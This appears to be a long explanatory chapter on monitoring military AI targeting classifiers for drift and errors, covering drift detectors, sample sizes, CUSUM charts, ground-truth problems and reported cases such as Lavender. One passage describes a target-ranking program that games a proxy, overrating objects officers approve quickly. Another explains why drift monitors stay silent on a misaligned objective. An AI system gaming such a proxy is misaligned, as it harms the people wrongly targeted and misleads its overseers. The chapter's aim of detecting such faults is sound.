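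Label shift is a change in how common each class is, $P(Y)$, while the members of each class look the same as before. Suppose the drone's classifier detects 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of other vehicles. When launchers make up 10 percent of the traffic, 83 percent of its "launcher" labels are correct. If the enemy withdraws most of its launchers and they fall to 1 percent of the traffic, only 31 percent of those labels are correct, even though the classifier itself has not changed.

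Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose an army leaves a barracks and displaced families move in. The roofs look the same from above, but the correct answer has changed from "military" to "civilian". DataEval gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs to a different one.

A label-free monitor cannot detect concept drift that leaves the input distribution $P(X)$ unchanged. It computes its statistic from the inputs alone, so the statistic has the same distribution as before, and the monitor raises alarms only as often as it would by chance. Adding the model's predicted labels and confidence scores doesn't help, because a frozen model computes those from the same inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free methods for concept drift therefore rely on the assumption that $P(X)$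 and $P(Y\mid X)$ tend to change together.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) built artificial data streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. A detector that compared only the inputs detected a covariate shift after about 1,000 examples and raised no false alarms. When Oda instead changed the rule linking inputs to answers, the same detector missed the change in every run.

### Comparing a reference window with a live window

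Most input monitors follow the same procedure:

1. Engineers store a reference window, for example 1,000 pictures from the tests before fielding.
2. They reduce each picture to a short list of numbers, called features, because a picture has too many pixels to compare directly. The features often come from inside the classifier.
3. The monitor collects a live window, say the latest 200 pictures, and reduces them in the same way.
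4. It measures how far apart the two windows are and calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.
5. It raises an alarm if the p-value is below a threshold, commonly 0.05.

The methods differ mainly in step 4. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes one feature at a time. Let $F(z)$ be the share of pictures in a window whose feature is at most $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows' curves:

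$$D = \sup_z \big|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{live}}(z)\big|.$$

If 20 percent of the reference pictures but 55 percent of the live ones are darker than a certain level, $D$ for brightness is at least 0.35. A monitor that tests many features has many chances of a false alarm, so engineers often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Testing features one by one also misses changes in how they combine. If trucks and earthworks are each as common as before but now appear together, neither feature's distribution will change.

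Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features at once. It needs a similarity function $k$, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical pictures and close to 0 for two very different ones. With $\bar{k}$ for the average similarity over pairs of pictures, $R$ for the reference window and $L$ for the live one,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{LL} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RL}.$$

If both windows come from the same source, pictures from different windows are about as similar as pictures from the same window, and the result is near zero. The monitor shuffles the pictures between the windows many times and recalculates the result each time to estimate how large a value chance could produce.

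A third method is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell reference pictures from live ones, and then test it on pictures it has not seen. Being right about half the time means it found no difference between the windows. If it does clearly better, the windows differ, and an analyst can look at the live pictures it identified with the highest confidence, which on the drone's road would probably show pipes.

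A simpler check compares only the labels that the drone's classifier gives. Suppose it produced these counts:

| | "Launcher" | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Live week | 14 | 186 | 200 |

Altogether, 44 of the 1,200 vehicles received the label "launcher". If nothing had changed, one would expect that share in both windows, which means 36.67 launcher labels in the reference window and 7.33 in the live week. The other two expected counts are 963.33 and 192.67. Each observed count $O$ differs from its expected count $E$ by 6.67, so the chi-squared statistic is

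$$\sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = 6.67^2\left(\frac{1}{36.67}+\frac{1}{7.33}+\frac{1}{963.33}+\frac{1}{192.67}\right) \approx 7.55.$$

Chance would produce a value this large about 0.6 percent of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. The value would be the same whether the enemy had brought up more launchers, farmers had brought out their pipe trucks, or someone had parked decoys along the road. In the first case, the classifier is working well. The calculation also assumes that the 200 vehicles are independent. If the drone filmed one pipe truck five times and the monitor counted it as five vehicles, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

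### How often the tests catch a change

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early systematic comparison of these methods. They altered standard sets of handwritten digits and small color photographs by adding noise, rotating and shifting the pictures, or removing examples of one class. They then recorded how often each method detected the change at a threshold of 0.05.

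The best method overall applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to each label. It detected 19 percent of the shifts from 10 pictures, 47 percent from 100 and 79 percent from 10,000. A domain classifier needed more data, detecting 21 percent from 100 pictures and 67 percent from 10,000. Shifts that affected only some of the pictures were harder to detect. When a tenth of the pictures had changed, the best method detected 25 percent of shifts from 100 pictures and 54 percent from 1,000. It detected faint noise only 10 percent of the time, even with 10,000 pictures.

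Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one test, the reference pictures showed objects from one range of angles and the live pictures showed them from the other side. The method detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they proposed that a person label the pictures most typical of the new window so that engineers could check the model on those. This still needs ground truth, but for far fewer pictures than a full test.

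Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to separate the two without labels. Their method, D3M, trains the model's last layer to represent many slightly different versions of the model that all fit the training data. These versions mostly agree with the main model on familiar inputs, but disagree more on inputs that the training data did not prepare it for. Engineers record the highest disagreement rates on familiar data before fielding, and the monitor raises an alarm when the disagreement rate on live data exceeds nearly all of them.

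The table compares D3M with seven other detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, tissue slides from other hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected to closely resemble an older benchmark. It gives the share of harmful shifts each detector caught from 50 examples.

| Detector | Heart patients | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
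| Tests on the model's output probabilities | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Distance between features (relative Mahalanobis) | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| H-divergence | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The significance level was 0.10, so a detector that raised alarms at random one time in ten would have beaten four of these eight on CIFAR-10.1. The three that did well there all compare the predictions of several models. Detectron, the strongest of the three, needs the original training data while it runs, so anyone who captured a drone using it would also get the drone's training images. D3M does not need the training data while it runs, but its results varied a lot from one training run to the next, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points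 on the heart patient data.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records from successive half-years. The patients changed but the model's accuracy barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms, as a commander would want. However, D3M works from inputs alone, so it can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Confidence scores and the Air Force experiment

Another approach is to watch how confident the model is. If a classifier gives label $i$ the probability $p_i$, the entropy of its answer is

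$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

An answer of 0.91 for "launcher" and 0.09 for "truck" has an entropy of 0.30, and an even split has 0.69, the maximum for two labels. The monitor compares entropy scores from the live window with those from the reference window, usually using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. According to DataEval, this method doesn't flag changes that don't affect the model, such as a difference in lighting that leaves its answers just as certain. But it also misses mistakes that the model makes with confidence.

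The best-known public example of a military image recognizer failing under new conditions has this weakness. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program had learned to find one surface-to-surface missile at a time in data from a sensor with a slanting view. Testers then tested it on finding several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

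The 90 percent figure was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. A monitor that compared inputs would very likely have raised an alarm, because a different sensor at a different angle produces plainly different pictures, but one that tracked confidence might not have. The remarks are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. They come from one official, give no sample size, and describe a deliberate test of an experimental program nearly five years ago, not a fielded system that drifted.

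### Detectors for single inputs

Comparing windows can show that a batch of pictures has changed, but a few strange pictures in a large batch may not change the statistic much. Out-of-distribution detectors score each input separately. A nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of the reference pictures and measures how far a new picture's features are from the closest stored ones. Engineers set the alarm distance so that only a small share of familiar pictures, perhaps 1 percent, exceed it.

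A reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on normal inputs rebuilds abnormal ones badly, so the detector uses the size of the error as its alarm score. For an image, the error can be plotted pixel by pixel, so dust on the lens would appear as a patch in the same place in every frame. The same method works for telemetry. An autoencoder trained on normal combinations of signal strength, frame rate and temperature can detect a combination that never occurred in normal use, even when each reading is within its usual range. This helps find sensor faults and jamming, but the error has little to do with whether the system labels an input correctly.

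Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on a classifier's own features or confidence have a flaw that no adjustment will remove. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories, so it may represent an unfamiliar object almost the same way as a familiar one. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. Because training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, the features of the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on feature distance scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An autoencoder trained on the pictures doesn't depend on the classifier's features, but Li and colleagues find that generative models also have limits.

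The public evidence closest to a battlefield system comes from researchers at the US Navy's information warfare center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize ten types of military vehicle in radar images. They trained on simulated images with heavy added noise, which helped the classifiers work on real ones. They set a nearest-neighbor detector to flag about 1 percent of familiar images and applied it to several other sets. They then compared the share it flagged with the classifiers' accuracy.

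Across four trained models, the detector flagged 48 to 92 percent of simulated images without the added noise, yet the models classified those images well. It flagged 16 to 32 percent of real radar images taken from similar angles, and the models did worse on them. On real images taken from a much higher angle, it flagged 82 to 96 percent, and accuracy fell, as expected. Even on these higher-angle images, the model with the most flagged images was the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such detection "cannot be used as a proxy measure for model performance".

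This result is partly due to their unusual training method, since clean images count as unfamiliar only for a model trained on noisy ones. But the mismatch can also occur outside radar. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, warns that shifts detected without labels may not affect a model's overall performance.

### False alarms over weeks of use

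A monitor that tests once a day at a threshold of 0.05 has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, because $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$. Crews that receive many false alarms tend to ignore them or switch them off.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days of census records without drift. The population stability index, a histogram comparison common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than 0.5 days on average at every batch size. When Singh added drift to one feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of drift days, a domain classifier on at most 46 percent, and maximum mean discrepancy on almost none.

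Singh also claims that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it. Those counts are well below the 1.5 days of false alarms expected by chance at a threshold of 0.05, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases. The finding about small batches is better supported, and it matters for a drone that sees only 50 vehicles a day.

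Oda's own monitor had the best record of these recent tests, but it needs the right answers (ground truth). It trains one model to tell old examples from new ones using the inputs alone, and another using both the inputs and the right answers. If the second model does better, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In 40 runs the monitor raised no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. It detected all 30 changes and identified the type of each. When Oda delayed the right answers by 1,000 examples, the monitor detected concept drift 1,000 examples later, so if the answers come from patrols, it cannot detect concept drift until the patrols report.

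None of these rates applies directly to a weapon. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that testing is difficult because the start of drift in real data is usually unknown and artificial drift is often unrealistic. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also questions how reliable current evaluations are.

### Tools and figures in the public record

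The Pentagon has paid for software, DataEval, that implements most of the methods described here. DataEval is part of JATIC, a suite of tools for testing AI systems, and includes Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, maximum mean discrepancy, domain classifiers, entropy monitoring and detectors for single images. According to its documentation, very large batches trigger alarms over trivial differences, small ones can miss real drift, and finding confident mistakes requires checks against ground truth. DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* teaches the method with a public collection of photographs, in categories such as cats, sofas and potted plants, instead of operational images, so it provides no evidence of how well the tools work on a fielded system.

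Accounts of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran discuss the number of targets struck more than the system's accuracy. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, and reports that critics blamed targeting errors on overreliance on AI. That count does not measure how often the software was right, or whether its error rate changed with weather or terrain.

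One of those strikes hit a primary school in Minab on February 28 and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, connects the strike to failures in aging target databases and an overlooked note that the site was a school. An input monitor would have done little to catch this kind of error, because a camera records the same picture of a building whether or not its database entry is correct.

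### What an alarm implies about the objective

A drift alarm is evidence that conditions have changed, but a wrong objective does not need changed conditions to cause errors.

A classifier with the lopsided scoring rule, for example, has labeled every doubtful vehicle a launcher since its first day. The reference window contains the same doubtful vehicles, mislabeled in the same way, so a monitor that compares current data with that window detects no difference. The errors may be frequent, made with high confidence and all in one direction without raising the alarm rate above its usual 5 percent.

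A classifier that relies on earthworks to identify launchers can also fail undetected when trucks begin to park beside earthworks. Trucks and earthworks are both familiar, so tests on single features may show no change. The classifier may represent a truck beside earthworks in almost the same way as a launcher beside earthworks, just as the network that Li and colleagues trained represented dogs like cats. A domain classifier that uses the original pictures could detect the new combination, but only if enough trucks parked there.

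Silence from the monitor is therefore worth something only if the monitor would have detected the drift in question. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of a misaligned objective over drift by

$$\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid M)}{P(\text{silence}\mid D)} = \frac{0.95}{1-d},$$

where $M$ is a misaligned objective at work on familiar inputs, $D$ is drift, and $d$ is the probability of detecting that drift. The detection rates that Rabanser and colleagues measured give an idea of the range. With 1,000 pictures, all of them altered, their best method had $d = 0.84$, and silence would multiply the odds by about six. With 100 pictures, a tenth of them altered, $d$ was 0.25 and the factor is only 1.3. If the suspected cause is concept drift with unchanged inputs, $d$ equals the false-alarm rate of 0.05, the factor is exactly one, and silence is no evidence at all.

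A drift alarm does not rule out a fault in the training objective. Suppose the drone moves to a region where farmers build earth banks beside their fields. The inputs have changed, so the alarm is correct, but the classifier makes more mistakes because it learned to look for earthworks instead of launchers. A commander who blames the drift will probably order retraining. If launchers also stand beside earthworks in the new training pictures, the retrained classifier will have the same fault. Oda's monitor resets its reference window to the new conditions after every alarm. This helps it catch the next change, but any errors the classifier is still making become part of the new baseline.

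## How many checked outcomes does it take to tell a systematic deviation from noise?

A monitor that counts mistakes can catch a wrong objective even when the inputs have not changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* explains that tracking the error rate directly detects a loss of performance, but only works if someone supplies the correct answers. In war, getting each correct answer may require a patrol or hours of an analyst's time, so a commander has to know how many are enough to tell a systematic deviation from noise.

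Suppose the drone's classifier normally misidentifies 5 percent of the objects that its unit engages, and the rate then rises to 8 percent. An engagement is checked if somebody later established what the object really was.

### A fixed sample

The simplest test sets the number of checks in advance. Its designer chooses two risks. The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 5 percent, and the power $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real rise to 8 percent. Common choices are 5 percent and 80 percent. With $p_0$ for the normal rate, $p_1$ for the raised one and $\sigma_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ for the standard deviation of a single result at each rate, NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the number of cases as

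$$N \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_{1-\beta}\,\sigma_1)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The values of $z$ come from the normal curve: a random draw falls below 1.645 in 95 percent of cases and below 0.842 in 80 percent. So

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.2179+0.842\times 0.2713}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 19.56^2 \approx 383.$$

In 383 checked engagements, an analyst would expect about 19 errors at the normal rate and 31 at the raised rate, and the test raises an alarm at 27 or more. The normal curve only approximates the distribution of error counts, and the correction NIST recommends for this raises the required number of checked engagements to about 416.

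The size of the rise matters most, because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent takes 44 checks, while detecting one from 5 to 6 percent takes more than 3,000.

The figure of 383 also depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the normal rate is known to be exactly 5 percent. If the unit has to estimate that rate from an earlier period, chance variation in both periods affects the comparison. *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase* (Telford, 1992) describes a two-sample test for this situation, with missiles as the example. To detect a rise from 5 to 8 percent, a test of that kind requires roughly 700 to 850 checked cases in each period, depending on its exact form.

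The formula also treats engagements as independent. If they come in raids of five and outcomes within a raid have a correlation of 0.25, each case carries half as much information, so the unit needs 766 checks instead of 383.

### Stopping early

A unit would rather not wait for the 383rd check if the first hundred have already settled the question. But it can't apply the fixed-sample test after every case, because each repetition raises the probability that noise alone will cross the test's threshold. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test designed to be applied after every case.

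The test keeps a running score of how much better a rate of 8 percent explains the results than a rate of 5 percent does. Each error adds

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}=\ln\frac{0.08}{0.05}=0.470,$$

and each correct result changes the score by

$$\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}=\ln\frac{0.92}{0.95}=-0.032.$$

The analyst stops checking when the score reaches one of two limits. The analyst concludes that the rate has risen if the score is at least $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\ln 16=2.773$, and that it hasn't if the score is at most $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\ln\frac{0.20}{0.95}=-1.558$. From the start, six errors in a row would reach the upper limit, and 49 correct results in a row would reach the lower one.

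Wald's approximation for the average number of checks, which *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* sets out, divides the average score at stopping by the average gain per case. If the rate really is 8 percent, the score ends at the upper limit 80 percent of the time and at the lower limit 20 percent of the time, so

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\approx\frac{0.80\times 2.773+0.20\times(-1.558)}{0.08\times 0.470-0.92\times 0.0321}=\frac{1.907}{0.00808}\approx 236.$$

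If the rate is still 5 percent, the same calculation gives an average of about 192 checked outcomes. The true averages are somewhat higher because the last error usually pushes the score past the limit, not exactly to it. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two risks needs fewer observations on average at either rate.

A single run can take longer than the average of 236 outcomes. The test takes longest when the true error rate lies between the two rates being compared. At about 6.4 percent, errors and correct results cancel each other out, and the average rises to around 286. Some runs will go past 383, so a unit with a deadline has to set a maximum run length.

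Such savings matter when each check destroys something expensive, as in Telford's missile example. A fixed test used nine missiles, and a sequential one averaged about five, to detect a rise in defective missiles from 15 to 40 percent with a power of about 75 percent and a false-alarm risk of about 15 percent. These numbers are so small because the error risks are much higher than in the drone example and the rise is much larger.

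### A running chart

Wald's test ends with a verdict, but a classifier that passed in May can go wrong in June. Page's cumulative-sum chart, introduced in 1954 and usually called CUSUM, keeps going. It uses the same scores, with a floor at zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+w_t),\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}+0.470 & \text{error}\\ -0.032 & \text{correct result}\end{cases}$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. About 15 correct results cancel one error, so the sum keeps returning to zero while errors are rare and climbs once they make up more than about 6.4 percent of cases. Without the floor at zero, a spring with few errors would leave the sum far below zero, and a bad summer would have to bring it back up to zero before it could start climbing toward the limit. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe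 this problem in simpler charts of surgeons' results, where good runs can mask poor ones.

Choosing the limit means trading false alarms against delay. The table gives approximate averages for the drone example, starting from a sum of zero.

| Limit $h$ | Checked cases between false alarms, rate 5% | Checked cases from the rise to the alarm, rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 270 |
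| 4 | 8,500 | 390 |
| 5 | 24,000 | 520 |

Raising the limit by one roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds about 120 cases to the delay. No limit removes false alarms altogether. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* notes that the chance of at least one alarm approaches 100 percent as monitoring continues, and recommends setting the limit by simulating as many cases as one expects to see.

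Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses the same theory to study how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started hallucinating. The theory's simplest rule gives the shortest achievable delay as $\ln\gamma / D$, where $\gamma$ is the average number of cases between false alarms and $D$ is the average evidence per case after the change. The rule holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. For the drone, with $\gamma=2{,}800$ and $D=0.0081$, it gives about 980 cases, more than three times the delay in the table.

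Itkin's experiments also show that a delay figure can make a monitor look better than it is. The best detectors raised the alarm within 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments) of the first invented one, but only in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. With the misses counted, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of changes a monitor missed as well as its reaction time.

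Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) showed that scoring items one by one detects a changed proportion substantially faster than charting them in batches. CUSUM charts have a long industrial record. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues write in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that DuPont ran more than 100,000 of them daily. DuPont usually started each sum halfway to its limit. This head start is useful just after engineers retrain a classifier, when the repair may have failed. With a limit of 3 and a starting value of 1.5, the average delay in the drone example falls from about 270 cases to about 180, while the interval between false alarms shrinks only from about 2,800 to 2,500.

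Engagements differ in difficulty, as surgical operations do. Cordier and colleagues gave each of 10,974 operations in Lyon its own expected risk, calculated from the patient's age, illnesses and type of surgery. The same adjustment would suit the drone. Suppose the normal error rate is 2 percent in clear light and 15 percent in fog, and the chart is set to detect a rise of the same relative size as before, which multiplies the odds of an error by 1.65. An error then adds 0.49 in clear light and 0.41 in fog, while a correct result subtracts 0.013 in clear light and 0.093 in fog. A week of fog will no longer set off the alarm by itself. But the adjustment can hide a fault if the engineers estimated the normal rate in fog from a classifier that was already misreading foggy pictures.

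*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) used a CUSUM chart to compare an image classifier's stated probabilities with what the objects turned out to be. The chart signaled only after a new subtype of object appeared. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, which would help a military that buys its classifier from a vendor. In the test, the new subtype appeared all at once. According to the study, the alarm would take longer if new objects appeared only occasionally, as they would on a road.

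### Missing ground truth

A drone unit may never learn what most of its targets were, whereas a surgeon learns within weeks how nearly every operation turned out. If the unit checks one engagement in ten, chosen at random, it needs about 3,830 engagements to complete 383 checks. That would take about 11 days at the pace of strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, but over two years for a unit with five engagements a day. A software update during those two years could make the earlier results irrelevant.

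Checks in war are also seldom random. Patrols go where the road is safe, and complaints come from places where survivors can reach a telephone. If errors are twice as likely to be checked as correct strikes, because families protest, a true error rate of 5 percent will look like 9.5 percent. If errors are half as likely to be checked, a true rate of 8 percent will look like 4.2 percent, and the unit will think its classifier has improved. A change in which strikes are checked can therefore look like a change in the system's accuracy. The cuts to US Central Command's civilian-casualty team could have distorted any error rate based on the team's findings in this way.

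Choosing the cases to check at random, before anyone knows the results, prevents the bias as long as the unit reports the cases it could not reach. Suppose it selects 383 engagements, patrols reach 323 of them, and 17 of those prove to be errors. The error rate among the checked cases is 5.3 percent. But the 60 unreached cases could all be correct or all be wrong, so the error rate for all 383 could be anywhere from 4.4 to 20.1 percent. A larger sample would not narrow that range if the same fraction of cases remained out of reach.

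Late ground truth causes a milder version of the problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a blind period, when an organization has only substitute evidence of unknown quality. One common substitute is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. This method usually overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For the Air Force's experimental missile finder, it would have given an accuracy near 90 percent when the true figure was about 25 percent.

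*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using a limited number of checks where they help most. The method tracks a gradual shift in the inputs, estimates how far accuracy has fallen, and triggers new labeling when that estimate becomes too uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it guided the choice of labels better than other strategies did. It assumes that conditions change slowly, but an enemy has good reason to change them abruptly. A unit that picks cases this way also can't use the raw error rate among them in the 383-case test, because the formula assumes a random sample.

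### Wrong ground truth

The people who check can be wrong too. Let assessors catch 80 percent of the classifier's errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of its correct results. At the normal rate, the share of cases they flag is

$$0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.05=0.0875,$$

and after the rise it is $0.08\times 0.80+0.92\times 0.05=0.11$. More than half of the flags at the normal rate are mistakes by the assessors. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 2.25, and the scatter has grown. With these rates, the NIST formula gives about 1,050 checked cases. If the unit checks only one engagement in ten, it needs about 10,500 engagements.

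An analyst who knows the assessors' own error rates can estimate the true rate by subtracting 0.05 from the flagged share and dividing by 0.75. But if tired assessors begin to flag 8 percent of correct results instead of 5, the flagged share becomes 11.6 percent, and the correction gives a true rate of 8.8 percent even though the classifier hasn't changed.

When assessors make random mistakes, it takes more cases to detect a systematic deviation. Mistakes they share with the classifier are more serious, because extra cases don't help. For example, an assessor who looks at the same dusk picture that misled the classifier may also mistake pipes for launch tubes. Assessors might catch 80 percent of the classifier's errors overall and still catch none of this kind.

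### Battle damage assessment

For most strikes, the nearest thing to ground truth is battle damage assessment, the military process of estimating what a strike hit and with what effect. Analysts use weapon video, later overhead images, intercepted communications and sometimes a visit to the site. Much of their work is checking whether the weapon struck the point it was aimed at and whether the object still functions, and the strike on the pipe truck was a success by both measures.

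The weapon may also destroy the evidence of what it hit, since a burned-out truck and launcher can look much alike from above. Analysts who know that the target was listed as a launcher may identify the wreck as one. A unit's first account can also be badly wrong, as the Vincennes report was on the day of the shootdown. A fairer procedure would hide the original label from the analysts and mix in strikes whose targets are already certain.

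Armed forces rarely publish how often a ground inspection overturns an assessment made from the air, so the 80 and 5 percent used above are illustrative. To estimate the share of errors that assessors catch, to within 10 percentage points and with 95 percent confidence, inspectors would need about 62 confirmed errors. At an error rate of 5 percent, they would have to visit about 1,240 strike sites to find that many, which is more than the test on the classifier itself would take. Staged targets on a firing range would supply known errors much faster, but they wouldn't show how well assessors do when an enemy hides the wreckage.

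Assessment after strikes also covers only the objects that someone attacked. It can reveal that the classifier mistook a truck for a launcher, but not that it mistook a launcher for a truck, because that launcher was never attacked. Strike records will therefore show errors in one direction even if the classifier makes both errors equally often. To measure both kinds, a unit has to send people to inspect a random sample of the objects it did not attack.

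### A deviation in one kind of situation

A fault confined to one setting barely changes the overall error rate. If dusk engagements make up 5 percent of the total, and only their error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, the overall rate moves from 5 to 5.15 percent. Detecting that increase in the overall rate would take about 132,000 checks. Testing dusk engagements separately would take 383 checks, and a unit would collect that many dusk engagements over about 7,660 engagements of all kinds.

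However, faults of this kind are often large where they occur, and large deviations can be detected from few cases. If the classifier mislabels half of the pipe trucks it meets at dusk, five checked trucks are usually enough to reveal the problem. Two or more errors among five would occur only 2.3 percent of the time at the normal error rate of 5 percent, but 81 percent of the time if half the labels are wrong. It is harder to know that pipe trucks at dusk are the cases to check.

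### What the errors have in common

The rate test also misses any deviation that has been part of the normal 5 percent since the first day. To find such a deviation, investigators have to look at which cases went wrong.

A small number of errors can show that a system is erring in one direction more than expected. Suppose that in tests before fielding, 60 percent of the classifier's errors were false alarms (a truck labeled "launcher") and 40 percent were misses. In the field, a random sample that includes objects left alone contains 20 errors, 18 of them false alarms. If the mix of errors had not changed, 18 or more of the 20 would be false alarms only about 0.4 percent of the time. At the normal error rate, 400 checked cases would produce about 20 errors, so the total alone would not have revealed the change. Measured quantities reveal direction after even fewer checks. The location estimates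 that averaged 12 meters too far east would stand out after two or three surveyed points.

Clustering of errors is another sign of a systematic deviation. In a different set of 400 checked engagements, 60 took place at dusk, and those 60 included 9 of the 20 errors, compared with the 3 expected from an even spread. The probability of 9 or more by chance is about one in a thousand. This suggests that the errors are linked to dusk, but the cause could be poor light, a shift change in the operations room or a seasonal change in traffic.

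A more specific sign is a pattern of errors that favor whatever the system's builders or users measured. For example, developers might tune a target-ranking program to maximize the number of strikes that officers approve. That number is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the real goal because it is easier to count. A program that had learned to maximize it would overrate the kinds of object that officers approve quickly, because those errors raise the count, but would seldom overrate equally ambiguous objects that officers tend to refuse. There is no reason to expect sensor faults or most kinds of drift to produce this pattern.

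Two other causes might explain the lean. Enemy decoys are designed to be approved as targets, and officers under pressure to produce targets may approve weak cases of their own accord. Investigators can separate the program's effect from the officers' by scoring its proposals before anyone approves them, and they can check the wreckage for decoys. If the lean remains, the natural next step is to examine the tuning rule. If the rule explicitly rewarded approvals, the problem is a badly specified objective. If the rule was sound, a misaligned objective becomes more likely.

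### Searching for patterns

All of these tests assume that investigators chose the pattern before looking at the errors. Usually they start with the errors and sort them by light, cargo, district, sensor, operator and hour until something stands out. If they test 100 independent groupings with nothing wrong at the 5 percent level, they will flag five on average, and the chance of flagging at least one is over 99 percent.

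For 100 groupings, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.05 percent, so the dusk cluster, at about 0.1 percent, no longer passes. It would have been strong evidence if somebody had named dusk in advance. The ten errors in 1,000 that all fell among twelve pipe trucks would pass after correction for any realistic number of groupings, since chance would produce that result less than once in $10^{21}$ samples.

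The better remedy is new data. If the dusk error rate is 15 percent, as 9 errors in 60 suggest, 44 more dusk engagements would be enough to test for the deviation at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. An investigator who can't wait can split the old records at random, search one half for patterns and test only the best candidate on the other. Splitting halves an already small number of errors, and it works only if nobody looks at the second half before choosing the candidate.

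### The Lavender sample

The best-known report of an outcome check on a wartime targeting system is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. It describes an Israeli army system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's selections about two weeks into the war. They found it 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorized its sweeping use. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man (excerpted in Longreads, 2024).

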